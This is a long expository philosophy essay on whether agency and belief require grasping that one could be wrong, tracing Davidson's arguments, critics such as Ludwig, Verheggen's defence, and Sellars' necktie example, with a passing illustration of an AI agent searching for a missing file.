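# Agency, reasons and the capacity to grasp that one could be wrong

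## Acting for a reason, and three ways of standing to error

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. A person who signs a letter acts, but a person who catches malaria does not, and neither does a stone that rolls down a hill. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. One influential answer is that agents do things for reasons, and that a reason combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave the best-known version of this answer in 1963. Over the next two decades, he came to think that nothing can have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be false. If he was right on all counts, only something that can grasp that it might be wrong is an agent, which seems to exclude newborn babies, dogs and perhaps every computer program. Other philosophers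 accept part of the argument, or hold that belief, or agency itself, requires much less.

### Doing something and having something happen to one

The difference between what people do and what happens to them seems obvious but is hard to state. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of his papers from 1963 onwards, Davidson (2001) gives a short diary of one morning. He got up, shaved, and spilled his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper, and these are all things he did. Being woken by the sound of a violin and stumbling on the edge of a rug happened to him, and dozing is perhaps a borderline case. Grammar doesn't show which is which, since "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form. Many verbs don't show it either, because people cough, blink and roll out of bed both on purpose and not.

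According to Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. A man who tips out his cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee, spills the coffee intentionally. If he tips it out on purpose but believes that it holds tea, he does not spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still his act because he intentionally emptied his cup. If somebody jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, spilling it is not his act, because he did nothing intentionally.

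Mistakes count as actions by this rule. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but someone who misreads a sign is still reading it, and means to read it correctly. An officer who sinks the *Bismarck* with a torpedo, believing it is the *Tirpitz*, has still performed the action of sinking the *Bismarck*. A mistake of this kind requires an aim that the result falls short of, so the rolling stone, which has no aim, cannot make one.

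Philosophers call this way of thinking the standard conception of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it comes from Davidson and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, and it has two parts: intentional action is more basic than action in general, and acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor, E. J. Lowe and others reject it because they think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent. Davidson had a reply to the easier version of this objection. He suggested that when people say they did something "for no reason", they usually mean they had no *further* reason beyond wanting to do it.

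### What a reason is

The word "reason" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action and help to justify it, from motivating reasons, which move the agent to act. An icy road is a normative reason to drive slowly, even for a driver who has not noticed the ice. Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is about motivating reasons, whether good or bad.

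His proposal is that such a reason always has two parts. One is a pro-attitude, his term for any state of favouring something: a desire, an urge, a moral view, a sense of duty, a passing fancy. It need not involve thinking the thing worthwhile. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, Davidson remarks, and never for a moment think it worth doing. The other part is a belief that connects the action with what the person favours. Davidson calls the pair the primary reason for the action, and he puts a condition on it, which he labels C1. Take an action A under a description d. Something is a primary reason for A under d only if it consists of

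- a pro-attitude of the agent towards actions that have a certain property, and
- a belief of the agent that A, under d, has that property.

The clause about descriptions is needed because a reason explains an action under some descriptions and not under others. Suppose a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but it would be absurd to say that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light, even though the flipping and the alerting are the same event. He did alert the prowler, but he did not do so intentionally.

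The belief that forms part of a primary reason can be false and still explain the action just as well. Davidson describes a man who wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. His desire and his false belief together explain why he boarded the plane marked "London". They don't explain why he boarded a plane to Ontario, unless one adds that the plane was going there. So the account allows for error from the start, because explaining what people do requires knowing what they believe, and their beliefs may be false.

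In Davidson's early papers, the same belief has two roles, and Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, complains with some justice that Davidson confused them. The man at the switch has a general belief that turning on the light would illuminate the room. He could have had this belief without touching a switch, so it can exist before the action and help cause it. He also believes that this particular flipping of the switch will illuminate the room. He cannot have that belief before he acts, because there is not yet any flipping for it to be about. On Hunter's reading, this second belief is the man's awareness of what he is doing.

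### Reasons as causes

C1 does not distinguish having a reason for an action from acting for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise would help, yet exercise only because his friends are at the gym. Davidson thought that only causation could account for the difference, so his second condition, C2, is that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Lepore and Ludwig recount that the orthodoxy in 1963, under the influence of Ludwig Wittgenstein, was that explanations by reasons could not be causal explanations. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus, so thoroughly that many philosophers now treat the causal view as obvious.

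Two of the objections Davidson faced still come up. One was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light and turning on the light seem conceptually connected. Davidson answered that causation holds between events however we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, yet the fire still had a cause. The other objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law links desires and beliefs to actions. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Davidson held that when reasons cause an action, some law must cover the case, but it may well be a law stated in terms of physics or neurology rather than reasons.

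If reasons are causes, people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive caused the act.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The two halves of a primary reason relate to the world in opposite ways. Anscombe gave the classic illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list says "butter" but the man buys margarine. He has made a mistake in his shopping, which he can't correct by changing the list. If the detective also writes "butter", the mistake is in the notebook, and the detective can correct it by changing the word to "margarine".

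Beliefs are like the detective's record and desires are like the shopping list. Philosophers say that belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, because when a belief and the world disagree, the belief should change. Desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, because the person tries to change the world to match the desire. A woman who learns that there is no beer in the fridge has to give up the belief that there is some, but she can go on wanting a beer. Her desire is unsatisfied but not false. Only states with a mind-to-world direction of fit can be false, which is why arguments about error concentrate on beliefs.

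### The climber

Davidson himself showed that C1 and C2 together do not define acting for a reason. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. A pro-attitude and a matching belief have caused the event, but the climber never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains.

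Some deviant causal chains are easier to handle. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. One can say that a killing is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the killer planned. The climber's case is harder, because the deviation lies between his attitudes and the movement of his hand, before he has begun to carry out any plan. The attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

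Hunter notes that the climber also lacks practical knowledge, Anscombe's term for the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves, inferring it or hearing it from others. He finds it puzzling that Davidson never used this to exclude the case. Perhaps Davidson took this awareness to be identical with the action. Whatever caused the action would then also cause the awareness, so the awareness could not be an independent test of the causal chain.

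Davidson's early account also failed to cover intentions that are never acted on. In 1963 he had treated talk of "the intention with which" a person acts as a way of redescribing the action, and had assumed that no separate state corresponded to it. But if someone intends to build a squirrel house and never starts, there is no action to redescribe. By 1978 he accepted that intending is a state in its own right, probably present in ordinary action too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of action now go further and agree with Michael Bratman that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires and have their own part in planning and in guiding what people do.

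Neither difficulty weakens the requirements for agency. The climber shows that a desire and a belief are not enough for acting for a reason, and philosophers who add intentions add a further requirement. Both difficulties leave in place the requirement that matters for the rest of the argument, that whoever acts for a reason has a belief.

### Being wrong, correcting, and knowing that one could be wrong

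So far, a belief has only had to be something that can be false. Having a state that can be false falls far short of understanding that it can be. In Anscombe's story, the notebook contains the mistake, but only the detective can recognize it. Three terms help to mark the distinctions.

*Fallibility* is being able to represent things as they are not. *Error correction* is changing a state or an output in response to a mismatch, with or without thinking that one was wrong. *Grasp of error* is understanding that what one believes may be false, because the world does not depend on one's believing it. Something can have one of these without having all three. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is fallible, at least in the loose sense in which gauges represent anything, but it corrects nothing. A stubborn man may understand that he could be wrong about his neighbour and still never revise his opinion.

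A **thermostat** set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when its sensor reads 18. It corrects an error by bringing the room into line with the setting, as a shopper brings the basket into line with the list, but it does nothing to bring its reading into line with the room. If a lamp under the sensor makes it read 25 in a freezing house, the heating stays off. So a thermostat can go wrong in the loose sense that a fuel gauge can, but it cannot correct the wrong reading, and we are not tempted to say that it grasps anything.

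The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and goes up a maple instead, but the dog misses the swerve and barks up at the oak. We would naturally say that the dog wrongly thinks the cat is in the oak. If it then sees the cat in the maple and runs across, it has corrected itself in the direction that belongs to belief, by changing how it takes things to be. But it may not have grasped that it had been wrong, because a new state can replace the old one in guiding its behaviour without the dog having any thought about the old one.

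**A person feeling for a coin.** A woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, but she reaches in and finds nothing. Like the dog, she stops acting on one view of things and starts acting on another. But she can also think, "I was sure it was there, and it wasn't." She is then thinking about her own belief and comparing it with the pocket, which was empty all along, whatever she believed. The example is Davidson's, and he uses her surprise to argue that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief.

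**An AI agent and a missing file.** The software industry uses "AI agent" for a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, that uses tools to carry out a task. The name leaves open whether the system is an agent in the philosopher's sense. Suppose the task is to change a setting in a file. The model produces a command to open the file, and the computer returns a message that the file does not exist. The model then writes something like "The file isn't where I expected, so I'll search the other folders", followed by a command to search them. This is certainly error correction, and it is more flexible than the thermostat's because the whole plan changes. The system is also fallible, if anything in it represented the file as being there.

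An observer has only the dog's behaviour to go on, but the language model also produces the words the woman might have used to express her grasp of error. It learned to produce such words from an enormous quantity of text by people who had that grasp. The words could be a sign of the same understanding or a by-product of the training, and the episode with the file is consistent with either. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson declined to say whether the way computers come into existence is all that keeps them from being rational.

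### The chain

With these terms in hand, the argument from agency to the grasp of error comes down to four conditions.

1. Something is an agent only if it does some things intentionally, and therefore for reasons.
2. Something acts for a reason only if it has a pro-attitude and a belief that together explain why it did what it did.
3. Something has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, that is, the understanding that there are states which represent things as being so and can be true or false.
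4. Something has the concept of belief only if it grasps error: it understands that what it believes may be false, because the world does not depend on its believing it.

Each condition states something necessary for what comes before it, so if all four hold, anything without a grasp of error is not an agent. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject at least one condition. Ginet, O'Connor and Lowe reject the first, as do those who think that simple organisms act without having beliefs. Conditions 1 and 2 come from Davidson's papers of 1963 and 1971, which contain no hint that the man at the light switch needs a *concept* of belief to have reasons. Conditions 3 and 4 come from his later work, and people who accept the first two often reject the third because it implies that Malcolm's dog has no beliefs.

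The chain can also fail without any single condition being false, if "belief" means something different in condition 2 than in condition 3. The state that sends the dog to the oak may be enough like a belief to explain what the dog does, and so to satisfy condition 2, without being the richer kind of state for which condition 3 is plausible. If so, the step from one condition to the other depends on an ambiguity. To defend the chain, Davidson has to argue that no such simpler state counts as a belief or can supply a reason, and he can't do so just by adopting a definition that excludes the dog.

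## Davidson's argument from belief to the grasp of error

If the state that sends Malcolm's dog to the oak tree is a belief, the chain breaks at its third condition. Davidson argued in two papers that the state is not a belief. "Thought and Talk" (1975) left many readers unpersuaded, so he gave a different argument in "Rational Animals" (1982). When he reprinted the second paper in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he warned that its considerations are nothing like a proof and rest partly on what he thought we know about creatures like us.

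Both papers argue that a creature has thoughts only if it can interpret what others say. "Thoughts" here covers every propositional attitude, meaning any state of believing, wanting, fearing or hoping that something is so. The thesis is weaker than it may sound, because Davidson allows that people have thoughts they can't put into words, and he doesn't think that thinking is silent speech. His argument for the thesis involves the grasp of error. He argues that belief requires the concept of belief, that the concept of belief requires the idea of objective truth, and that only language supplies that idea. The chain from agency to the grasp of error includes no claim about language, so it could hold even if this last step failed.

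### What the dog would have to believe

Malcolm told the story to show that dogs think, and he had a decent case. Running to the oak and barking up into it is the sort of behaviour that usually justifies saying what someone believes.

Davidson replies by asking whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oldest tree in view, which the oak happens to be, and whether it believes that the cat has gone back to the tree it climbed last time. These questions would make sense about a person, who can believe that the cat is up that oak without having any idea how old the oak is. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports semantic opacity, meaning that replacing one description with another description of the same thing can make a true report false. "Thought and Talk" has a similar case. We say that a dog knows its master is home, but if the master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank,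 does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thinks we have no real idea how to decide, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that we are reporting a belief at all.

Davidson argues that the dog must pick out the tree somehow, even if we leave its way of thinking about the tree out of our report and say only that the dog thinks, of that tree, that the cat went up it. To pick it out as a tree, the dog needs some general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, or burn. It doesn't need any particular one of these beliefs, but if it has no beliefs of this kind, nothing makes its supposed belief a belief about a tree.

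The general doctrine behind these questions is the holism of the attitudes, which says that nobody can have just one attitude. To wonder whether a gun is loaded, a person must believe, among many other things, that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable object, though he needn't believe that it is loaded or that it isn't. Beliefs also stand in logical relations, and a belief that lost most of its logical relations to others would no longer be the same belief. Davidson concludes that anyone with beliefs must be largely consistent and largely right. Mistakes need a background of true beliefs, and if someone makes too many mistakes, it becomes unclear what he is mistaken about. Davidson's example is the claim that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. If they had no idea that the earth is a large, cool, solid body going round a hot star, they may not have been thinking about the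 earth at all. Davidson doesn't settle whether they were, because he only wants to make us less sure that they held this belief.

Holism is plausible, but it doesn't count against the dog's having beliefs as strongly as Davidson's questions suggest. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, replies with one of Davidson's own comparisons. Davidson had compared describing a creature's attitudes to assigning numbers to temperatures. We can do that in several good ways, because we have to choose a zero and a unit, and nobody infers from this that things have no temperature. Our concepts have more structure than a dog's, so "up that oak" and "up the oldest tree in sight" may both be acceptable ways of mapping our concepts onto whatever the dog has. If so, our questions are too fine-grained for the dog, but it could still have beliefs. Davidson himself concluded at this point only that there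 probably can't be *much* thought without language.

Davidson also had to deal with the fact that explaining animals' behavior by their beliefs and desires obviously works, for dogs and even for frogs, and that we have no practical alternative. He responds with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might have no better way to explain its movements than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed that moving as it did would achieve this. This observer might be justified but would be wrong. Davidson says that he himself knows better because people who had that desire and those beliefs built the missile to move that way.

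So explanations in terms of belief can succeed when there is no belief. That doesn't show that the dog is like the missile, and Davidson admits two differences. Many animals behave much more like people than missiles do, and we often have no better explanation of their behavior. He still needs to name something that belief requires and the dog lacks.

### Surprise

Davidson's candidate is the concept of belief. He argues for this step in only a few lines at the end of "Thought and Talk". He thinks a creature can't have a belief without the concept of belief, because having a belief requires understanding that one might be mistaken, and understanding this means grasping the contrast between true and false belief. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the dog has beliefs, since they already deny that having a belief requires any understanding of mistakes.

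"Rational Animals" tries to fill the gap. Malcolm had distinguished two levels of thinking. On the lower level, a dog is aware that the cat went up the oak. On the upper level, which Malcolm thought required language, a creature is also aware of being aware of it. Davidson denies that there is a lower level, arguing from the nature of surprise with the example of the coin in the pocket.

When the woman who was sure of her coin finds the pocket empty, she replaces one belief with another. Davidson argues that to be surprised, she must also be aware of the contrast between the two. That awareness is a belief that her earlier belief was false, and nobody can have it without the concept of belief. Being startled is different, since even a creature with no beliefs could be startled. Davidson then claims that anyone with the large stock of beliefs that holism requires must be open to surprises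 of this kind. It follows that no one can have beliefs without having the concept of belief.

Davidson does not claim that all thinking is self-conscious, or that whoever believes something also believes that he believes it. A man can go all morning without thinking about his own mind, provided he can notice when one of his beliefs turns out false.

Most of this is easy to accept if "surprise" is used in Davidson's sense, but the claim about the large stock of beliefs is harder. He asserts it without much argument, and most of his critics' objections are to this claim. Events can show a creature's beliefs to be false and lead it to change them, but it doesn't follow that the creature will notice that it has changed them. When the dog sees the cat in the maple and runs across, its view of things has changed. Davidson needs to explain why a creature whose views change only in this way has no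 views at all.

An example by the philosopher Donald Weiss shows how hard it would be to settle the matter by observation. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on earth. He never meets another creature and has no language, and we watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal in his fire and hammers it, but it won't bend, even when he tries again more slowly. He walks about in agitation, then sits staring straight ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it into shape. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

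Davidson complains that Weiss's vocabulary begs the question, but he agrees that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and reflective thoughts. Since Arthur has no language, he would then be a counterexample to the thesis of both papers. So Davidson has to hold that Arthur isn't really surprised, however surprised he looks through the mirror, and for that he needs an independent argument that surprise requires language.

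### The idea that things are so whatever one believes

The step from the concept of belief to the grasp of error comes before any claim about language, and it is the easiest step to defend. Someone who knew that people have beliefs, but had no idea that those beliefs might be false, would have missed the point of the concept. So anyone who has the concept must also have the idea of objective truth. Davidson explains in *Externalisms* that beliefs are objective in the sense that they are true or false and that their truth nearly always depends on matters independent of us. Even a wildly prejudiced belief is objective in this sense. The woman with the empty pocket has the idea of objective truth if she can think that her belief about the coin did not match her actual finances.

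A creature can tell colours, tastes and shapes apart, learn in ways that keep it alive, and react to a new stimulus as it has come to react to similar ones. None of this, however successful, shows that the creature grasps the difference between what it believes and what is so. But an essay on the Open MIND website, in a section headed *Davidson's Master Argument*, suggests that a less demanding concept of belief might be enough for interpreting other minds.

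Davidson came to hold that all thought depends on a grasp of error. Marcia Cavell, his widow, who introduced his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), summarises his paper "The Problem of Objectivity" (1995) as arguing that thought requires the concept of making a mistake by the creature's own lights, and that a creature without that concept has no other concepts either. In her account, he also separates two questions that the tradition since Descartes had conflated: how we can justify believing in a world independent of our minds, and how we come to have the idea of such a world. Davidson thought philosophers had neglected the second question, and he answered it by appealing to language.

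### The man bolted to the earth

In "Thought and Talk", Davidson reaches his answer by thinking about interpreters, as he usually does. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out, he investigates the nature of belief by taking the stance of a radical interpreter, someone who has to work out from scratch what a stranger means and believes. This approach already rests on a substantial assumption, that the conditions for attributing beliefs to a creature tell us what it takes to have them.

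An interpreter can observe that a speaker holds a certain sentence true when it is raining nearby, but why she holds it true depends on both what the sentence means and what she believes. If speakers were never wrong, he could match each sentence to the conditions in which people hold it true. Since they are sometimes wrong, he has to assume that they are mostly right and then allow for mistakes. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of a friend who says "Lo, a rabbit" when you can see that the animal is a hedgehog. She might use "rabbit" for hedgehogs, but the two of you have talked about rabbits before without trouble, and she can't see the animal's head from where she is standing. It makes more sense to conclude that she is wrong about the animal. This is why anyone who interprets speech has a use for the idea of false belief.

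"Thought and Talk" goes further and claims that we get the idea of belief *only* from its role in interpretation. The example doesn't support the "only". It shows that conversation is enough to give the idea a use, but something else might be enough too.

In "Rational Animals", Davidson admits that to complete the argument he would need to show that the contrast between belief and truth can come only from the idea of a truth that speakers share. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he writes, adding that he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at the contrast. He offers an analogy instead of an argument. If I were bolted to the earth, he says, I could tell the direction of many objects but not their distance. I might deal with them successfully and still be unable to give any content to the question of where they were. A man who can move can triangulate by sighting the object from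 both ends of a baseline of known length. The baseline and the two angles fix the distance. Davidson suggests that our sense of objectivity comes from another kind of triangulation, in which two creatures each interact with the same object and language forms the baseline between them.

The analogy fits Davidson's conclusion less well than he seems to have noticed, because a person who can move can triangulate alone by taking one sighting, walking, and taking another.

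In a lecture note titled *Donald Davidson*, Murphy uses his own example to show why a companion might matter. Two monkeys belong to a species that screams and climbs a tree at the sight of a lion, and each has learned to react to the other's scream as it would to a lion. One day the light is poor, and one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistake in front of it. A lone monkey that failed to climb would have an unpleasant experience, but Murphy doesn't think this would enable it to think it had been wrong.

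So far, the second monkey has only seen the first respond differently from itself. To see a mistake, it must take the other's response to be *wrong*. Davidson was insisting on something like this by 1991. In a passage that Ludwig quotes from "Epistemology Externalized", he says that one creature's observing another does not give either of them the concept of objectivity. Only communication does, because communicating requires awareness that one shares thoughts and a world with others.

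### The argument from error

Ludwig, a philosopher at Indiana University, turned these scattered remarks into an explicit argument so that he could see which parts carry the weight. He calls it the argument from error. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error, that is, of a way things are independently of how it believes them to be.
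2. A creature has the concept of error only if there is scope for applying the concept in its experience and behaviour.
3. There is such scope if, and only if, the creature shares a language with another creature and communicates with it, or has done so.
4. Therefore, a creature has the concept of error only if it shares a language with another and communicates with it, or has done so.
5. Therefore, a creature has the concept of belief only if it does the same.

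If we add the claim that belief requires the concept of belief, it follows that there can be no thought without language. The two premises that need defending are those about scope and language.

The thought behind the scope premise, which Ludwig traces back to Kant, is that nobody has a concept if nothing in his experience could ever call for its use. But there are four ways to read it. One can require that the creature has actually used the concept, or only that it is disposed to use it when the occasion arises. One can also require that the circumstances really warrant the use, or only that they seem to from the creature's point of view. Applied to the concept of error, with conversation as the setting, the four readings come out like this:

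| | The use is objectively warranted | The use is subjectively warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual use** | The creature has talked with others and applied the concept correctly | The creature has had experiences just like those of talking with others, and has applied the concept in response |
| **Disposition to use** | The creature would apply the concept correctly if it talked with others | The creature would apply the concept if it had such experiences |

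Davidson needs the most demanding combination, actual use with objective warrant. Ludwig doubts both halves. We judge which concepts somebody has by what he can do with them, not by his history, so a disposition to use them should be enough. Against the need for objective warrant, Ludwig recalls an objection that Barry Stroud raised in 1968 to arguments of this type. A brain in a vat with experiences exactly like yours would never have come across a physical object, yet it seems as well placed as you are to have the concept of one. Denying this requires a principle that ties having a concept to being able to verify that it applies.

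Ludwig doesn't claim to have settled either question, but the answers make little difference. Even on the weakest reading, the creature must be able to respond to the right experiences as a speaker would, and something that can do that has a language. That reading drops only the requirement that the creature has ever talked to anybody. Nobody disputes that conversation gives scope for the concept of error, so the argument depends on the other direction of the premise about language, that nothing else does.

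### Finding out by oneself

Ludwig first suggests that one thinker at two different times can supply the two perspectives. Someone sees what looks like a man on a hillside and walks towards him. Two minutes later, from closer up, the walker sees only a small withered tree in that place. The belief that a man was there earlier doesn't contradict the belief that a tree is there now. But the two don't fit with the walker's other beliefs: that two objects can't be in the same place at once, that withered trees don't take root within minutes, and that men don't turn into trees. The walker has to give up one of these beliefs, and the obvious candidate is the belief that there was a man.

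Ludwig acknowledges that the walker could restore consistency without the concept of belief, by simply dropping a belief, as Malcolm's dog may do. But if the walker has the concept, he has an occasion to use it here. Attributing a false belief to his earlier self makes better sense of what happened, just as attributing one to your friend makes better sense of what she said about the hedgehog. The scope premise requires only such an occasion, and this one arose with nobody else on the hill. Going back over a calculation after it has led you into trouble would provide another.

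A defender of Davidson might say that the walker has the concept only because he learned it from other people, which may well be true of human walkers. But the language premise is the stronger claim that a creature that had never talked to anyone would have no use for the concept, and the walk up the hill seems to be a use for it.

More than a century earlier, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a case with both ingredients. In "Questions Concerning Certain Faculties Claimed for Man" (1868), he argued that children infer their own selves from their ignorance and error rather than perceiving them directly. A child hears that the stove is hot, says that it isn't, then touches it and finds out that it is. Peirce thought the child has to suppose that there is a self in which the ignorance resides to make sense of this. Other people's words matter because the child discovers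 that they were right and he was wrong, but he discovers this by touching the stove.

Davidson also can't accept the order of events in Peirce's example, where the child denies that the stove is hot before he has any notion of being wrong. Davidson would probably reply that the denial is not yet a full-fledged thought. In a 1998 paper, he describes a child's first one-word sentences, such as "mama", "no" and "blue", as mere preliminaries to thought, because the child is not yet aware of the distinction between what is believed and what is the case. That reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on the claim that belief requires the concept of belief, so it can't support that claim.

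### Reading another mind without words

Perhaps one point of view at two times is not enough, and the idea of error does require a second thinker. Ludwig also suggests that the two thinkers need not share a language. People at a window share no language with the dog, but they see that it has gone to the wrong tree and that it would behave differently if it knew where the cat was. They are already contrasting another creature's perspective with the facts.

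Davidson could exclude this possibility only by saying that there is no perspective to identify, because creatures without language have no thoughts. But that is the conclusion of his argument, and Ludwig rightly objects that he can't use it as a premise. Davidson's questions about the oldest tree in sight don't help, since they only cast doubt on how closely our concepts match the dog's.

Unlike the dog, the people at the window have a language, so the example shows that one can recognise a mistaken thinker without talking to it, but not that a creature without language could recognise one. Whether any animal or prelinguistic child attributes false beliefs to others is an empirical question, and Davidson was not entitled to settle it in advance with an analogy.

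### Which cause is the thought about?

In later papers, Davidson used triangulation to address a different problem, which is what determines what our thoughts are about. Some of his defenders think that this use rescues the argument about language. Davidson holds that the content of our simplest thoughts depends on what typically causes them. The thought that there is a cow is about cows because cows have typically caused it. But that thought has many other causes, including the light travelling from the cow to the eye, events at the retina, and the much earlier events that brought cows into existence. If we consider a single creature reacting to its surroundings, nothing seems to single out the cow as the thing it is thinking about.

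Davidson's solution is to add a second creature. Both react to the cow, and each reacts to the other's reaction. If we trace a line from each creature back through the causes of its response, the two lines cross at the cow. What happens at one creature's retina is ruled out as the relevant cause because it plays no part in causing the other's response. Davidson concludes that it takes two points of view to give the cause of a thought a location.

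Ludwig objects that two people's reactions have too many common causes to settle what their thoughts are about. When two people watching the news exclaim at the same moment, the picture on the screen is a common cause of their exclamations, but so is everything that led up to it, including the signal in the cable, what happened in the television studio, and events on the other side of the world. Davidson at one point proposed choosing the nearest common cause, but Ludwig notes that this would be the light just in front of the screen, which is not what the viewers are thinking about.

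### Myers and Verheggen's defence

In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen reply that critics go wrong by treating these as two separate arguments. Verheggen wrote the half of the book that deals with the question, and Ludwig sets out her case at length in a 2020 article before answering it.

Verheggen grants that two lions reacting to the same gazelle and to each other triangulate in a primitive way that requires no thoughts. But she does not think that this fixes what anything is about. In that respect the lions are no better off than a solitary creature, whom she calls the solitaire. The solitaire can also compare her own responses to similar causes, for example by looking at a table, looking away and looking back, or by walking around it and touching it. In Verheggen's view, physical causes alone do not determine the object of thought, however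 many creatures are involved. The creatures themselves determine it by taking each other to be responding to the same thing. They can do so only if they have the concept of error, and they can have that concept only if they talk. Definite thoughts and the grasp of error therefore arrive together.

If she is right, the walker on the hillside is no longer a counterexample. Without language he has no definite beliefs about men or trees, so he has no two beliefs to compare. It also would not be enough for a creature to seem to itself to be communicating, because its thoughts get their content from causes that it really shares with someone.

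In Verheggen's main example, a solitaire has regularly found berries on a blackberry bush, and one day she finds none. She could conclude that her belief about the bush was false, but she could just as well conclude that she walked past the right bush or took a wrong turn. Whichever conclusion she draws will be right by her own standard, which is the only one she has to meet. Suppose instead that two people are out picking. One says that this is the same bush, now bare, and the other says that they took a wrong turn. Neither can settle the disagreement simply by deciding, so they are forced to distinguish between what seems right and what is right.

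Ludwig finds this reading of Davidson attractive and doubts that Davidson would have objected to it, but he doesn't think it works. Two people can disagree about a bush only if they already have beliefs about it and the idea of being right, and in the example the pair are given these while the solitaire is not. If she has them too, she can find that new evidence contradicts what she thought. Her decisions can also be wrong by her own standard, because wrong decisions have consequences when she acts on them. If she decides that the berries are further along the path, she can walk there and find none.

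A fair comparison would describe what the solitaire and the pair do without assuming that anyone is thinking, and then ask what the pair's behaviour has that the solitaire's lacks. Ludwig constructs one. By chance, some sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form an exact physical duplicate of you, named Robin. She has no past and has never talked to anyone, but she is disposed to behave exactly as you would. She finds some blackberries, comes back a few days later, and finds the bush bare. She makes noises that sound like someone complaining in English that she knows it is the same bush because of the rock that looks like a duck's head. Later she lays out stones on the beach to spell "HELP".

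On another island, a second Robin appears together with Friday, a duplicate of your best friend. They meet, become inseparable, and one day disagree about a bush. Friday seems to say that the bush they picked last week was next to a rock that looked like a rabbit.

If Robin's behaviour when she is alone doesn't fix what she is thinking about, it is unclear how the behaviour of Robin and Friday together could fix what they are thinking about. The obvious way to interpret Robin is the way we would interpret you. Verheggen has to say that some radically different interpretation would fit her behaviour equally well. But then a corresponding interpretation should fit Friday before the two of them meet. Ludwig sees no reason why these two strange interpretations shouldn't also fit together after they meet, just as the ordinary ones do. In that case, adding Friday has not removed the indeterminacy.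 And if we can accept the ordinary interpretation for the pair, we should be able to accept it for Robin alone.

He also suspects that the reasoning is circular. Verheggen assumes from the start that something we can specify independently, such as the causes of a creature's behaviour, determines what its thoughts are about. Davidson believed this because he took language to be public. He reasoned that others must be able to work out what a speaker means, so public facts must determine it. To extend this from meaning to thought, he has to assume that thought and language are inseparable, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. One could instead support Verheggen's assumption by expecting science to reduce thought to something physical, but that would have been odd for Davidson, who denied that any such reduction is possible.

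Robin's case does little to show that the dog can think, though. She has never had a conversation, but she is disposed to speak English as well as you do, so at most she refutes the claim that thinkers must actually have communicated with someone, as Ludwig says. If we count Robin as having a language, Davidson can drop that requirement and keep nearly everything else, including the claim that only a creature able to speak and to interpret others can think. Creatures like Arthur are harder cases for Davidson, because they could not hold a conversation even with someone to talk to.

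## Grasping error as holding oneself responsible for being right

Davidson thought that people get the idea of error from talking with one another. Other philosophers think that grasping that one could be wrong consists largely in accepting responsibility for being right, whether to other people or to the facts. If a shop assistant says that a tie is green, for example, a customer can ask how he knows, and the assistant has to take the claim back if the tie is blue. Several of these philosophers' arguments are about knowledge, or about a seriousness that many people with beliefs never reach, though their arguments all seem to support the third condition in the chain, which says that belief requires the concept of belief.

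### The necktie shop

The shop assistant comes from "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. John sells neckties and has learned the colour words in the usual way, but he has only seen things in normal light. After installing electric lighting, he offers a customer a tie he takes to be green. The customer takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. He wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties and daylight changes it back, but the customer persuades him that this would be a very odd change. Eventually he learns to say, "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

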